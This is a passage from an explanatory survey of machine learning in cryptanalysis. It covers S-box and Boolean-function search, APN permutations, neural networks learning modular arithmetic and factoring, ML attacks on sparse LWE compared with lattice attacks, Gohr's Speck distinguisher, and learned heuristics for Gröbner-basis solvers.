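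Adding symmetry helps some methods but not others. Carlet and colleagues combined a genetic algorithm with local search, restricted it to rotation-symmetric functions and reached 241, apparently a first for an evolutionary algorithm. The same two additions made genetic programming worse on average, perhaps because its formulas were awkward for describing one output per group of inputs. Two papers from 2026 try other restrictions. *IDEM Enough?* evolves idempotent functions, which are rotation symmetric in a suitable coordinate system, and *A Matter of Representation* evolves sets of subspaces that can be used to build bent functions.

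The benefit to a cipher would be small. A function with nonlinearity 242 agrees with some affine function on 270 of 512 inputs, compared with 272 for nonlinearity 240. An attacker who relied on that agreement would need about 30% more data against the function with nonlinearity 242. The functions Kavut and Yücel found with this nonlinearity also don't return 0 and 1 equally often, and none of their Walsh values is zero, so adding a linear function can't correct the imbalance.

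Language models have so far contributed more to proofs than to records of this kind. In August 2026, researchers who used them to guide theorem proving announced a computer-assisted proof that a function of eight variables whose outputs are half 0s and half 1s cannot have nonlinearity above 116. If the preprint is right, the functions with nonlinearity 118 that earlier searches looked for do not exist.

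### Eight-bit S-boxes

An 8-bit S-box contains 255 Boolean functions, one for each way of XORing one or more of its output bits. The S-box's nonlinearity is the lowest nonlinearity among these functions. *Analysis and Comparison of Known and Randomly Generated S-boxes for Block Ciphers* (2025) gives 112 for AES, so no affine function agrees with any of the 255 on more than 144 of the 256 inputs. No 8-bit S-box with all outputs different is known to have a higher nonlinearity.

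A second score, differential uniformity, measures resistance to differential cryptanalysis. For an S-box F, it is the largest number of inputs x satisfying F(x ⊕ a) ⊕ F(x) = b, taken over all nonzero input differences a and all output differences b. Solutions come in pairs, x and x ⊕ a, so the lowest possible value is 2. Functions that reach it are called almost perfect nonlinear (APN).

The 3-bit S-box that sends 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 to 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 2 is APN because each of the seven nonzero input differences gives four different output differences. For example, the pairs of inputs that differ by 1 are (0,1), (2,3), (4,5) and (6,7), and their output differences are 1, 7, 3 and 5.

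The AES S-box has a differential uniformity of 4. It treats each byte as an element of a field with 256 elements, replaces it with its inverse (0 stays 0) and applies an affine map, which changes neither nonlinearity nor differential uniformity. Search from random tables does noticeably worse. *Generation of Nonlinear Substitutions by Simulated Annealing Algorithm* includes an S-box with nonlinearity 104 and differential uniformity 10. Genetic programming has matched the optimal values for rotation-symmetric S-boxes of up to 7 bits, but not for 8, according to *Insights Gained after a Decade of Cellular Automata-based Cryptography* (2024).

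The gap grows over several rounds. The bound of 2^−150 on four-round AES trails depends on the S-box's differential uniformity of 4. With a value of 10, the bound would be 2^−117, and the proof that no useful four-round trail exists would no longer work. A designer could add rounds, but that would make the cipher slower.

### Why search stalls

There are 256 factorial, or about 2^1684, 8-bit S-boxes with all outputs different. Nonlinearity alone does little to guide a search through them. It is always even for these S-boxes, so there are only 11 possible scores from 92 to 112, and huge numbers of S-boxes share each one. It also depends only on the worst Walsh value, so improving all the others does not change the score.

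Researchers therefore use a cost function that scores the whole set of Walsh values. In one annealing run in the same study, nonlinearity rose from 92 to 94 between two successive S-boxes, while the cost fell from about 120 million to 74 million. By around the 41,600th iteration, the cost was below 3 million and the nonlinearity was 102. This kind of scoring makes a nonlinearity of 104 attainable, but searches that start from random tables have not reached 112 with it.

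In *Testing CCZ-equivalence to permutations via projections of Walsh zero spaces*, Bellini (2026) measured how isolated the algebraic solution is. His score is zero for an APN function and rises with the number of repeated output differences. Field inversion on 8 bits scores 255. He used annealing to lower this score from 18 random S-boxes, with 20 million swaps of two outputs in each run, and the final scores were between 4,776 and 4,926.

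He then started from inversion and tried all 32,640 possible swaps. None lowered the cost, 255 left it unchanged, and the rest raised it by at least 222. Larger algebraic changes didn't lower it either. In one family of 33,660 modifications, 32,385 had the same cost as inversion and the rest had costs of at least 4,155. A search guided by this cost has no visible path to inversion from most of the space, or from inversion to anything better.

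### The search for APN permutations

An APN permutation is an APN S-box that gives every input a different output. These are plentiful for odd numbers of bits. Ciphers usually use even numbers, and people once conjectured that no APN permutations existed for those. There are none on 4 bits. In 2009 Browning, Dillon, McQuistan and Wolfe found one on 6 bits, and it is still the only known example for any even size, up to equivalence. The question of whether there are others is called the "big APN problem".

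They started from an APN function that gives some outputs more than once and used algebra and coding theory to turn it into a permutation, rather than searching among permutations. Writing each six-bit input next to its output gives 64 strings of 12 bits, and an invertible affine map can mix the input and output bits of these strings. If the first six bits of the new strings still take every value exactly once, the strings describe another function. If the last six bits do too, that function is a permutation. Two functions related in this way are called CCZ-equivalent, and if one is APN, so is the other.

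Researchers have since looked for more APN functions to transform, mostly quadratic ones, in which the formula for each output bit multiplies at most two input bits together. A search by Bellini that imposed almost no added structure found all 13 classes of quadratic APN functions on 6 bits in three seconds. On 7 bits it found at least 194 of the 488 classes, and on 8 bits it found nothing in 36 runs of 30 million steps each.

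Searches can find far more functions from a well-chosen starting point. In *Millions of inequivalent quadratic APN functions in eight variables*, Beierle, Langevin and colleagues (2025) started mainly from functions with 8 input bits and 4 output bits that are bent in every combination of outputs. An earlier study had classified all 92,515 quadratic ones. Adding output bits one at a time produced 3,775,599 new classes of APN functions, compared with 32,892 known before, and the team estimates the total at about six million. In *Quadratic APN Functions in Dimension 8 via Gröbner Basis Search*, Kuznetsov (2026) used algebra to search a symmetric subspace, and Bellini credits him with four further classes.

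None of the millions of APN functions that Beierle and colleagues found is equivalent to a permutation. On 10 bits, Bellini sampled 535 million quadratic candidates with various symmetries, found 105,595 distinct APN functions and tested them all without finding a permutation. Such a permutation may still exist, because almost all of these functions were quadratic and a non-quadratic one might be equivalent to a permutation. On 9 bits, where APN permutations exist, the recursive search in *New Instances of Quadratic APN Functions* (2020) found two new ones.

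Bellini, who used Claude to help prepare his code and the first draft of his paper, suggests program search as a next step. A language model could write programs that construct a permutation for any number of bits, and the cost function would score each one exactly. This would at least search general constructions, where good solutions have been found, instead of individual tables. No published search of this kind appears to have solved the problem or set a record for S-boxes.

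### From better S-boxes to attacks

Finding a better S-box gives designers another option but doesn't weaken any cipher already in use. The usual scores also don't measure every weakness. Inversion does very well on nonlinearity and differential uniformity, but its input x and output y satisfy xy = 1 for every nonzero x, which becomes a set of quadratic equations in the individual bits. The annealed S-box with nonlinearity 104 satisfies no quadratic equations, so it has less algebraic structure to exploit, but it is worse against linear and differential attacks.

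That structure has already helped an attacker. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) explains that the shortcut in Anthropic's July attack works because the AES S-box is built from field inversion rather than an arbitrary table. The shortcut depends on how inversion interacts with the rest of the cipher, so an evaluator that compared S-boxes only by nonlinearity and differential uniformity would not have revealed it.

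Attackers, too, use the Walsh transform and counts of output differences to find the affine approximations and differences that an S-box follows most often. An ordinary program can list them all almost instantly for a single 8-bit S-box, so better search would not help there. It could help attackers combine them into trails across many rounds, which are far too numerous to list.

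## How well do neural networks learn modular arithmetic, common divisors and factoring?

Researchers can train a neural network on solved examples of the arithmetic behind public-key cryptography and see whether it learns a method. Such networks fully learn modular addition when the numbers are small, partly learn to find common divisors, and barely learn to factor. They have also recovered secrets from weakened versions of LWE, though well-tuned conventional attacks have done the same with less computation.

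### Modular addition and multiplication

There are 113² = 12,769 possible additions modulo 113. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes training a network on a random 30% of them and testing it on the rest. Typically, such a network soon gets every training example right but does badly on the others. Then, after much more training, its accuracy on the unseen additions rises quickly to almost 100%. Researchers at OpenAI described this delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it "grokking".

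Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from a network's weights in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network places numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock, and 9 + 5 does leave 2 when divided by 12. For a modulus P, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/P, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network combines two angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as

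cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. At k = 1 and P = 113, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, which is too close to separate them reliably. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. With frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, for example, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2. Nanda's networks used three to eight frequencies, though *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings can produce different mechanisms.

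According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks learn modular multiplication by turning it into addition through discrete logarithms. For example, 5 is 3^5 modulo 17 and 11 is 3^7, so their product is 3^12, which is 4. This doesn't threaten cryptography, because the network has in effect learned a table of logarithms, which has 112 entries for a modulus of 113 but would have about 2^256 for a 256-bit prime.

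In *SALSA*, Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to multiply by a fixed secret number s modulo a prime q. This worked for q up to 22 bits, but took between 10q and 50q examples, enough to show the network almost every possible input several times. An ordinary program can find s from one example. If 5s leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 17, Euclid's algorithm gives 7 as the inverse of 5 modulo 17, so s is 11, the remainder when 7 × 4 = 28 is divided by 17.

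Longer sums are harder to learn. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found that grokking became weaker as the number of inputs rose from two to five. An LWE equation can add up hundreds of terms.

### Greatest common divisors

François Charton trained small transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers written as strings of digits. The table shows some of their answers, taken from *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023). The answers depend on the base the numbers are written in.

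| True divisor | 64 | 65 | 70 | 72 | 75 | 77 | 80 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in base 10 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 25 | 1 | 80 | 1 |
| Answer in base 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer in base 420 | 16 | 5 | 70 | 72 | 75 | 7 | 80 | 9 |

In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, the last two show whether it is divisible by 4 or 25, and the last four show whether it is divisible by 16. Divisibility by 3 or 7 depends on all the digits. The base-10 model therefore learned only divisors made from 2s and 5s, and answered with the largest of these that divided both numbers. If the greatest common divisor is 77 (7 × 11), its answer is 1. A model working in base 420 can also detect factors of 3 and 7 from the last digits, because 420 = 2² × 3 × 5 × 7.

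Overall accuracy can be high even when a model gets few divisors right. Two random numbers have greatest common divisor d with probability about 0.608/d², so always answering 1 is right 61% of the time. In base 10, a model that gets only 13 of the divisors up to 100 right (1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100) reaches about 84% accuracy.

The choice of training examples made a large difference. When Charton drew the two numbers uniformly, his best model got 38 of the divisors from 1 to 100 right. Showing it small numbers more often raised this to 73, and making large divisors more common raised it to 91. The models then also learned small primes that don't divide the base.

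Factoring methods need the greatest common divisor when the shared factor is a large unknown prime. In the earlier example of Pollard's rho method, Euclid's algorithm finds the factor 97 from 8,051 and 194 in two divisions: 8,051 = 41 × 194 + 97, and 194 = 2 × 97. The base-10 network would output 1 if it followed the pattern in the table.

### Factoring and the Möbius function

Small primes can also make a network look good at factoring. At least one of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides 77% of all whole numbers, so a network that checked only those four could usually name the smallest prime factor of a random number. It would find no factors of an RSA key, whose primes are hundreds of digits long. Counting correct bits is misleading too. The first and last bits of a 20-bit prime are always 1, so guessing the other 18 at random gets 55% of the bits right on average.

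A related target is the Möbius function μ(n). It is 0 if the square of some prime divides n. Otherwise n is called squarefree, and μ(n) is 1 or −1 depending on whether n has an even or odd number of prime factors. Thus μ(12) = 0, μ(15) = 1 and μ(30) = −1. Mathematicians know of no fast way to compute μ(n) for large n without factoring n.

In 2025 the mathematician David Lowry-Duda gave small transformers the remainders of n modulo the first 100 primes. They correctly predicted whether n was squarefree about 70% of the time, while always answering yes would be right 61% of the time. The smallest primes account for the gain. About 81% of odd numbers are squarefree but only 41% of even ones, so answering yes for odd numbers and no for even ones is right 70% of the time.

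For μ(n) itself, always answering 0 is right 39% of the time, and knowing whether 2 and 3 divide n can raise this to about 51%. But knowing this gives essentially no help in telling 1 from −1, which is the difficult part. Even predicting μ(n) perfectly would not break RSA, because μ is 1 for every product of two different primes.

### How SALSA finds an LWE secret

Each LWE equation, or sample, pairs a list of known coefficients a with a slightly wrong result b. SALSA trains a transformer on many samples to predict b from a, then uses the trained model to find the secret.

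Suppose the modulus is 16, the secret is (1, 0, 1) and a is (5, 9, 14). Without an error, b is 5 + 14 = 19, which is 3 modulo 16. Adding 8, half the modulus, to the first number in a changes b to 11, so the first secret bit is 1. Adding 8 to the second number instead leaves b at 3, so the second bit is 0. An attacker can't get these values from the owner of the key, but the trained network can predict them. Averaging the change in its predictions over many inputs reveals each bit. The attacker then checks the recovered secret against the original samples, where the leftover errors should all be small.

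The network doesn't have to be accurate for the attack to work. Wenger and colleagues often recovered the secret soon after the network first did better than guessing. Their largest case, a 128-bit secret with three 1s, took 46 hours on two graphics processors and used about 5 million samples. There are only 341,376 ways to place three 1s among 128 bits, so a simple program could try them all very quickly. The researchers did not claim in their 2022 paper that their attack was faster than existing ones.

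Few attackers could collect millions of samples under one secret. PICANTE, the 2023 successor, starts with only four samples for each number in the secret. It repeatedly selects some of these samples and uses BKZ, the lattice reduction algorithm described earlier, to combine them, producing millions of new samples with smaller numbers. According to *NoMod*, PICANTE can also recover secret bits from the transformer's attention maps, which record how strongly the transformer weighs each part of the input.

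Smaller numbers help because the sum exceeds the modulus less often. In one of the 2022 experiments, limiting the size of the numbers let SALSA recover secrets in which up to 30% of the bits were 1s, compared with 8% before. But BKZ shrinks only the later columns of numbers. Researchers call the secret bits for these columns "cool" and the rest "cruel".

| Attack | Secret numbers | Modulus | Nonzero secret numbers |
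|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA (2022) | 128 | 8 bits | 3 |
| PICANTE (2023) | 350 | 32 bits | 60 |
| VERDE (2023) | 512 | 41 bits | 63 |
| Alfarano and colleagues (2026) | 256 | 20 bits | 70 |
| Alfarano and colleagues (2026) | 512 | 41 bits | 75 |

A larger modulus generally makes LWE easier, because the errors are smaller relative to it. Another version, FRESCA, recovered a secret of 1,024 numbers with a 50-bit modulus.

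Earlier versions of the attack failed when more than three cruel bits were 1s. In *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) raised the limit to eight. They trained on more data and showed the network the same examples repeatedly. They also found the cool bits by running a regression, setting the bit with the least influence to 0, and repeating. With 256 secret bits, 33 of them 1s, and a 20-bit modulus, they estimate that their attack recovers 98% of secrets, compared with 33% for VERDE.

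Preparing the data took about 42 million processor-hours, or 4,800 core-years. Nearly all of that went into one set of 400 million samples, while 4 million samples for the larger problem in the table took about 100,000 hours. The team found that networks learned equally well from artificial samples, which take almost no computation to generate. These are useful for research, but an attacker who doesn't know the secret still has to reduce real samples.

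### SALSA and standard lattice attacks

*Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), by several members of the same group, compared attacks using the dimensions and moduli of real schemes but much sparser secrets. One was Cool and Cruel, a 2024 attack with no neural network, which tries the possible values of the cruel bits and then works out the cool ones. Another was uSVP, a standard lattice attack that looks for one unusually short vector containing the secret. For each attack, the table shows the most nonzero numbers a secret could contain and still be recovered, and the hours needed when many machines run in parallel. The figures come from Facebook Research's *Benchmark Results*.

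| Setting | uSVP | SALSA | Cool and Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber type, 2 × 256, 12-bit modulus | none in 1,100 h | 9 (36 h) | 11 (28 h) |
| Kyber type, 2 × 256, 28-bit modulus | none in 1,100 h | 18 (27 h) | 25 (53 h) |
| Kyber type, 3 × 256, 35-bit modulus | none in 1,100 h | 16 (39 h) | 19 (34 h) |
| 1,024, 26-bit modulus | none in 1,300 h | 8 (35 h) | 12 (22 h) |
| 1,024, 29-bit modulus | none in 1,300 h | 10 (49 h) | 12 (32 h) |
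| 1,024, 50-bit modulus | none in 1,300 h | 17 (29 h) | 20 (28 h) |

NIST standardized Kyber as ML-KEM. At its smallest standard size, about 352 of the 512 secret numbers are nonzero, so recovering a secret with only 9 or 11 nonzero numbers does not threaten it. The three settings with 1,024 numbers are closer to those used in homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data, where designers sometimes use sparse secrets for speed.

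SALSA did worse than Cool and Cruel in every setting, so the SALSA team's own benchmark shows no advantage from the neural network. The poor result for uSVP was also misleading. Specialists in lattice attacks had already challenged VERDE in the slides *Salsa Verde versus the Actual State of the Art* (Ducas, Postlethwaite and Sotáková, 2023). On two of its own test problems, VERDE used about 270 and 990 times as much processor time as conventional attacks. Jana Sotáková, one of the three specialists, had helped develop PICANTE.

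In *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE*, Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues (2026) responded to the benchmark by testing a refined version of a well-known trick it had left out. When most secret numbers are zero, an attacker can guess the positions of some of the zeros, delete those columns and solve a smaller lattice problem. In the table's first setting, with 11 nonzero numbers, this attack succeeded in five of six cases within 6 hours on one server with a single graphics processor. Cool and Cruel had succeeded in two of ten, and needed at least 28 hours on a cluster with 256 graphics processors.

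Karenin and colleagues also showed that Cool and Cruel is a version of a "dual attack" published in 2017. A dual attack combines samples so that most of the secret contributes very little, guesses the rest, and checks whether the leftover values cluster around zero. SALSA trains on the same kind of reduced data, and Karenin and colleagues think its network also carries out a dual attack.

Alfarano and colleagues say their 2026 attack outperforms methods without machine learning at comparable budgets. But they compare it with only one such method, Cool and Cruel, so it is unclear whether their attack would beat a well-tuned conventional one.

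### Why parity is hard for gradient descent

LWE is difficult for neural networks partly because a nearly correct guess at the secret often looks no better than a bad one. Parity is the simplest example. Suppose a label is the XOR of an unknown subset of the bits x, y and z, and the correct answer is x ⊕ z. The table compares the XOR of each subset with the label over all eight inputs.

| Guess | x | y | z | x ⊕ y | x ⊕ z | y ⊕ z | x ⊕ y ⊕ z |
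|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches out of 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Every wrong guess matches exactly half the time, even if it includes one or both of the right bits. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, estimates how a small change to each weight would affect the average error. That effect is almost the same for every possible selection of bits. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah proved that the typical difference for n bits shrinks like 2^(−n/2). For 40 bits it is about one part in a million, which is easily lost in the random variation between batches of examples.

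The statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993, generalizes this argument. A learner in this model never sees individual examples and can only ask for averages, such as how often x equals the label. Each answer may be wrong by up to some tolerance τ. Because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, one answer can rule out only about 1/τ² parities. There are 2^n parities on n bits, so the learner needs roughly τ² × 2^n questions. With a tolerance of one in a thousand, that is about a million questions for 40 bits and 2^108 for 128 bits.

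Other methods can avoid this limit. Algebra can solve the small problem above from three examples. If the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have labels 1, 1 and 0, the first and third show that z is in the selection, the second then rules out y, and the first then shows that x is in the selection too. This works because algebra uses each example exactly instead of averaging. It fails when the labels contain errors, as they do in LWE.

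Networks can still learn sparse parities because they have fewer selections of bits to tell apart. The 2026 LWE experiments show a similar pattern. With 64 secret bits and no lattice reduction, the network recovered secrets with three 1s from a million examples. With six 1s and noisy data, it needed 50 million examples shown 20 times each, or a billion training steps on single examples. Trying every secret with six 1s would take at most 75 million tests.

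Repeating training examples helped a lot in these experiments. The simplest versions of the theory assume fresh examples at every step, so they don't fully describe this kind of training. Showing the network intermediate results can help even more. If each example of a parity includes the running total as each selected bit is added, the network only has to learn to XOR two bits at a time. But an attacker doesn't have those running totals, which would reveal the secret.

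### Gohr's attack on Speck

Neural networks have done better against Speck32/64, a small cipher that encrypts 32 bits at a time in 22 rounds. In 2019 Aron Gohr used only a few of those rounds to encrypt pairs of messages with a fixed difference between them, and trained a network to tell the resulting ciphertext pairs from random ones. With seven rounds, the network was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a conventional method that used the complete distribution of differences between the two ciphertexts.

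Gohr turned this into a key-recovery attack on 11 rounds. The attacker guesses part of the key, undoes the last rounds, and uses the network to judge whether the result looks like output from a shorter version of the cipher. The attack took about 2^38 operations, compared with 2^46 for the best earlier 11-round attack. Conventional attacks already reached 14 rounds, although they took almost as much work as trying every key.

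In 2021 Adrien Benamira, David Gerault, Thomas Peyrin and Quan Quan Tan explained the network's advantage. The conventional method used only the difference between the two final ciphertexts. The network also used their actual values, which gave it some information about the differences one and two rounds earlier. Cryptanalysts had overlooked this useful information. Once the team understood it, they built a distinguisher without a neural network that was almost as accurate.

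### Murmurations of elliptic curves

A discovery in pure mathematics came about in a similar way. For an elliptic curve and a prime p, let a_p be p + 1 minus the number of points on the curve modulo p. For example, the curve y² = x³ + x + 1 has 9 points modulo 5, so a_5 = −3. Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver found that simple machine-learning models could predict a curve's rank, the number of independent rational points of infinite order, from these numbers.

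While investigating why this worked, they and the student Alexey Pozdnyakov averaged a_p over many curves with the same rank and similar conductors, where the conductor is a number that measures a curve's complexity. In 2022 they reported that the averages rise and fall in waves as p increases, with different waves for different ranks. They called the pattern "murmurations", after the movements of starling flocks. Nina Zubrilina later proved a formula for similar waves in modular forms, a related family of objects.

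Murmurations appear in averages over thousands of curves, while an attacker has to find a discrete logarithm on one particular curve. They have not led to an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. Their discovery shows that a trained model can lead mathematicians to a pattern they had missed in familiar data.

### From samples to algorithms

A language model that answers a parity or common-divisor question in one step may fail for the same reasons as these small networks. But if it writes out Euclid's algorithm or runs a program for Gaussian elimination, it doesn't have to learn the calculation from examples. Saarinen attributes the recent improvement in AI cryptanalysis partly to intermediate reasoning and the use of mathematical tools. He also mentions training on problems with checkable answers and a broad knowledge of published research. Of these four, the networks in these experiments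 had only checkable answers.

The statistical-query bounds also apply only to learning from averages over samples, not to a model that studies the structure of a cipher or a lattice. Gohr's network and the murmurations suggest a way to combine the two approaches: a trained network could detect an unexpected signal, and a person or a reasoning model could then work out its cause.

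## Do learned heuristics speed up the equation solvers used in algebraic attacks?

An algebraic attack describes a cipher as a system of equations in the unknown key bits and gives the system to a general-purpose solver. The solver makes thousands of choices that affect how long it takes but not whether its answer is right, so a neural network can make them without introducing errors. Experiments have found modest savings on small random systems and general benchmarks, but very few of them used a cipher.

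### A three-bit cipher as equations

Consider a toy cipher with key bits a, b and c. It XORs the key into a three-bit message, then replaces each bit x with x ⊕ (1 ⊕ y)z, where y and z are the next two bits, going round in a circle. (Keccak uses the same step.) Finally it XORs in the key again, shifted so that b meets the first bit, c the second and a the third. An attacker who knows that 000 encrypts to 010 can write down three equations modulo 2:

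| Equation | Same condition in words | As logical clauses |
|---|---|---|
| a + b + c + bc = 0 | a is 1 exactly when b or c is 1 | (a or not b), (a or not c), (not a or b or c) |
| a + b + c + ac = 1 | b is 1 exactly when a and c are both 0 | (not a or not b), (not b or not c), (a or b or c) |
| a + b + c + ab = 0 | c is 1 exactly when a or b is 1 | (c or not a), (c or not b), (not c or a or b) |

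Adding the first two equations gives c(a + b) = 1, so c is 1 and exactly one of a and b is 1. Then a + b + c = 0, so the first equation becomes bc = 0. Since c is 1, b must be 0 and a must be 1, which makes the key 101.

With more rounds, substituting one round into the next would produce enormous equations, so attackers add a new unknown for each intermediate bit. In 2002 Nicolas Courtois and Josef Pieprzyk described AES-128 with 8,000 quadratic equations in 1,600 unknowns. This is possible because the AES S-box is built from field inversion. Their proposed method for solving the system did not work.

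### Gröbner bases and what they cost

A Gröbner basis is an equivalent system of equations from which the solutions are easy to find. With a suitable ordering of the terms, one equation usually has a single unknown, and substituting its solutions into the other equations gives the remaining unknowns. For the toy cipher, the basis is a + 1 = 0, b = 0 and c + 1 = 0.

Bruno Buchberger published an algorithm for finding such a basis in 1965. Peifer, Stillman and Halpern-Leistner (2020), in *Learning selection strategies in Buchberger's algorithm*, illustrate it with the polynomials x³ + y² and x²y − 1:

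1. Take a pair of polynomials and multiply each so that their leading terms match. Here y times the first and x times the second both start with x³y.
2. Subtract one from the other. This leaves y³ + x, called the S-polynomial of the pair.
3. Simplify the result using the polynomials already in the set. If anything is left, add it to the set and pair it with every other member.
4. Stop when no pairs remain.

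In this example, adding y³ + x to the set creates two new pairs. Both simplify to 0, so the three polynomials form a Gröbner basis. Processing the pairs in any order gives a correct basis, but a bad order can add many unnecessary polynomials. Most programs choose the next pair by a simple rule. For example, "Degree" picks the pair whose leading terms have the least common multiple of lowest degree, and "Normal" refines this rule.

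Cryptographers generally use faster relatives of Buchberger's algorithm, such as Jean-Charles Faugère's F4, which process many pairs at once as rows of a matrix. According to *Symmetric Models for Syndrome Decoding* (2026), Gaussian elimination on such a matrix dominates the cost. The matrix has one column for each possible term up to some degree D, so for n unknowns the cost is roughly

C(n + D, D)^ω

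where C(n + D, D) is the number of terms and ω is the matrix-multiplication exponent. The right D is the solving degree, the lowest degree at which elimination produces the whole basis. *On the solving degree and complexity of Gröbner Basis computation* (2026) notes that it is hard to estimate directly, so researchers often bound it using the degree of regularity. Roughly, this is the lowest degree at which multiples of the equations' highest-degree parts can be combined to give every term of that degree.

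For 40 random-looking quadratic equations in 20 unknowns over a large field, the degree of regularity is 5. The matrix then has 53,130 columns, and solving the system takes about 2^44 operations with Strassen's exponent of 2.807. Doubling the number of equations and unknowns raises the degree to 7, the number of columns to 63 million and the number of operations to 2^73.

The AI-found matrix methods described earlier would help only slightly. For a matrix with 2^30 rows and columns, lowering ω from 2.807 to 2.792 cuts the work by a factor of 2^(30 × 0.015), or about 1.4, which is about half a bit of security. Many cipher equations are modulo 2, where AlphaTensor's 47-product method would cut the work by a factor of about 1.9. With the 2026 bound of 2.25, the same formula gives a factor of about 100,000, but such methods are impractical.

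Storing a matrix of this size in full, at one bit per entry, would also take 144 petabytes. Most entries are zero, so attackers can use methods that exploit the zeros, which don't benefit from faster multiplication of full matrices. Cautious designers already assume ω = 2, the lowest possible value, when they choose the number of rounds.

### Learning which pair to take next

Peifer and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small network to choose which pair of polynomials to process next, with a penalty for every polynomial addition. They restricted the problem to binomials (polynomials with two terms) because Buchberger's algorithm then never produces longer polynomials. On random systems with three unknowns and degrees up to 20, the network needed 22–37% fewer additions than the best standard rule. They did not measure running time.

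The network did much worse on slightly different systems. When about one polynomial in ten had an extra term, it averaged 4,170 additions, compared with 872 for the best standard rule. It still did well on many of these systems but chose almost at random on others. However, its choices on binomials suggested simply taking the pair whose S-polynomial has the lowest degree. This new rule needs no network, and it beat the standard ones by 12% on binomials and by 19–33% on the longer polynomials.

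*Feature Engineered Reinforcement Learning for S-pair Selection in Buchberger's Algorithm* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) extended the approach to polynomials of any length. The network's input is 17 statistics about each S-polynomial, such as its number of terms and average degree. The table compares the network with the Normal rule on five sets of 2,000 random systems. It gives the average number of operations per system and the total seconds for each set, including the time to run the network.

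| Unknowns, maximum degree, equations | Operations, Normal | Operations, network | Seconds, Normal | Seconds, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 10 | 61 | 49 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 3, 10, 3 | 196 | 220 | 18.7 | 28.6 |
| 3, 10, 10 | 278 | 148 | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| 3, 15, 10 | 1,176 | 642 | 97.1 | 61.2 |
| 4, 5, 10 | 157 | 107 | 6.1 | 7.2 |

The network reduced the work on four sets but saved time on only two. A retrained version of Peifer's network needs less preparation for each choice. It was the fastest method on two sets, though on one of them it beat Normal by less than 1%.

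The result for degree 15 is the most encouraging, because the overhead matters less when each step takes longer. A network trained only on systems of degree 10 did even better at degree 15, averaging 402 operations. But these systems have three or four unknowns, and none came from a cipher. Both studies compared rules within Buchberger's basic algorithm. A better choice of individual pairs may save less in F4, which takes many pairs at a time.

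### Predicting the solution directly

*A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) distinguishes between using a network to guide an exact algorithm and using one to replace it. Most of the work it covers uses networks as guides, because users of computer algebra expect exact answers.

In *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases*, Kera, Ishihara and colleagues (2023) tried replacing the solver with transformers trained on a million systems paired with their Gröbner bases. Computing that many bases would have taken too long, so they generated random bases and built a system from each by multiplying and mixing its polynomials. With five unknowns and fairly sparse systems, the transformer gave the exact basis 84% of the time modulo 7, but only 29% modulo 31. Modulo 31, it got the right terms 78% of the time, so most of its errors were in the coefficients.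 This is a serious weakness for cryptography, which mostly uses finite fields. They also say that transformers cannot be efficient for Gröbner bases in general and should specialise in a particular class of systems.

Malhou, Perret and Lauter (*HATSolver*, 2025) solved systems with up to 13 unknowns modulo 7 using a transformer that processes terms, then equations, then the whole system. It found the exact basis for 61% of the densest systems, taking about five minutes per system. Two standard programs finished 6.5% and 4.6% of them within two hours. The comparison excludes the computation used for training.

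At this size, an attacker could more easily try every assignment of values modulo 7 to the 13 unknowns. There are 7^13, or about 97 billion, few enough for an ordinary server. This would miss solutions outside the original field, which a Gröbner basis also describes, but an attacker doesn't need those. The test systems, like the training examples, were disguised bases, so the network may have learned to undo the disguise. Malhou and colleagues cite a proof that disguising bases this way produces sufficiently general systems, but the proof doesn't show that the network would work on equations from a cipher.

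*Computational Algebra with Attention* (Kera, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking a predicted Gröbner basis takes a full Gröbner computation, which cancels any saving. This matters less in an attack, because an attacker can test a proposed key by encrypting a known message. Even a network that found the key once in a thousand attempts would be very useful. The larger obstacle is that nobody has shown such a network working at the size of a real cipher.

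The 2025 study instead used a transformer inside an exact algorithm for border bases, which are close relatives of Gröbner bases. This algorithm repeatedly multiplies its polynomials by each unknown and simplifies the results, most of which are redundant. The transformer predicts which ones are worth simplifying. It can do this only a fixed number of times before the algorithm returns to its normal procedure, which guarantees a correct answer. On random systems with up to five unknowns, the guided version ran up to 3.5 times as fast as the same algorithm without the transformer. If each extra key bit doubled the solving time, the same speedup on a cipher would let an attacker handle fewer than two more bits.

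### Guessing and learning in a SAT solver

A SAT solver works on logical clauses instead of polynomials. It guesses the value of one unknown and works out which other values the clauses then force. When it reaches a contradiction, it backs up and records a new clause that prevents the same contradiction later.

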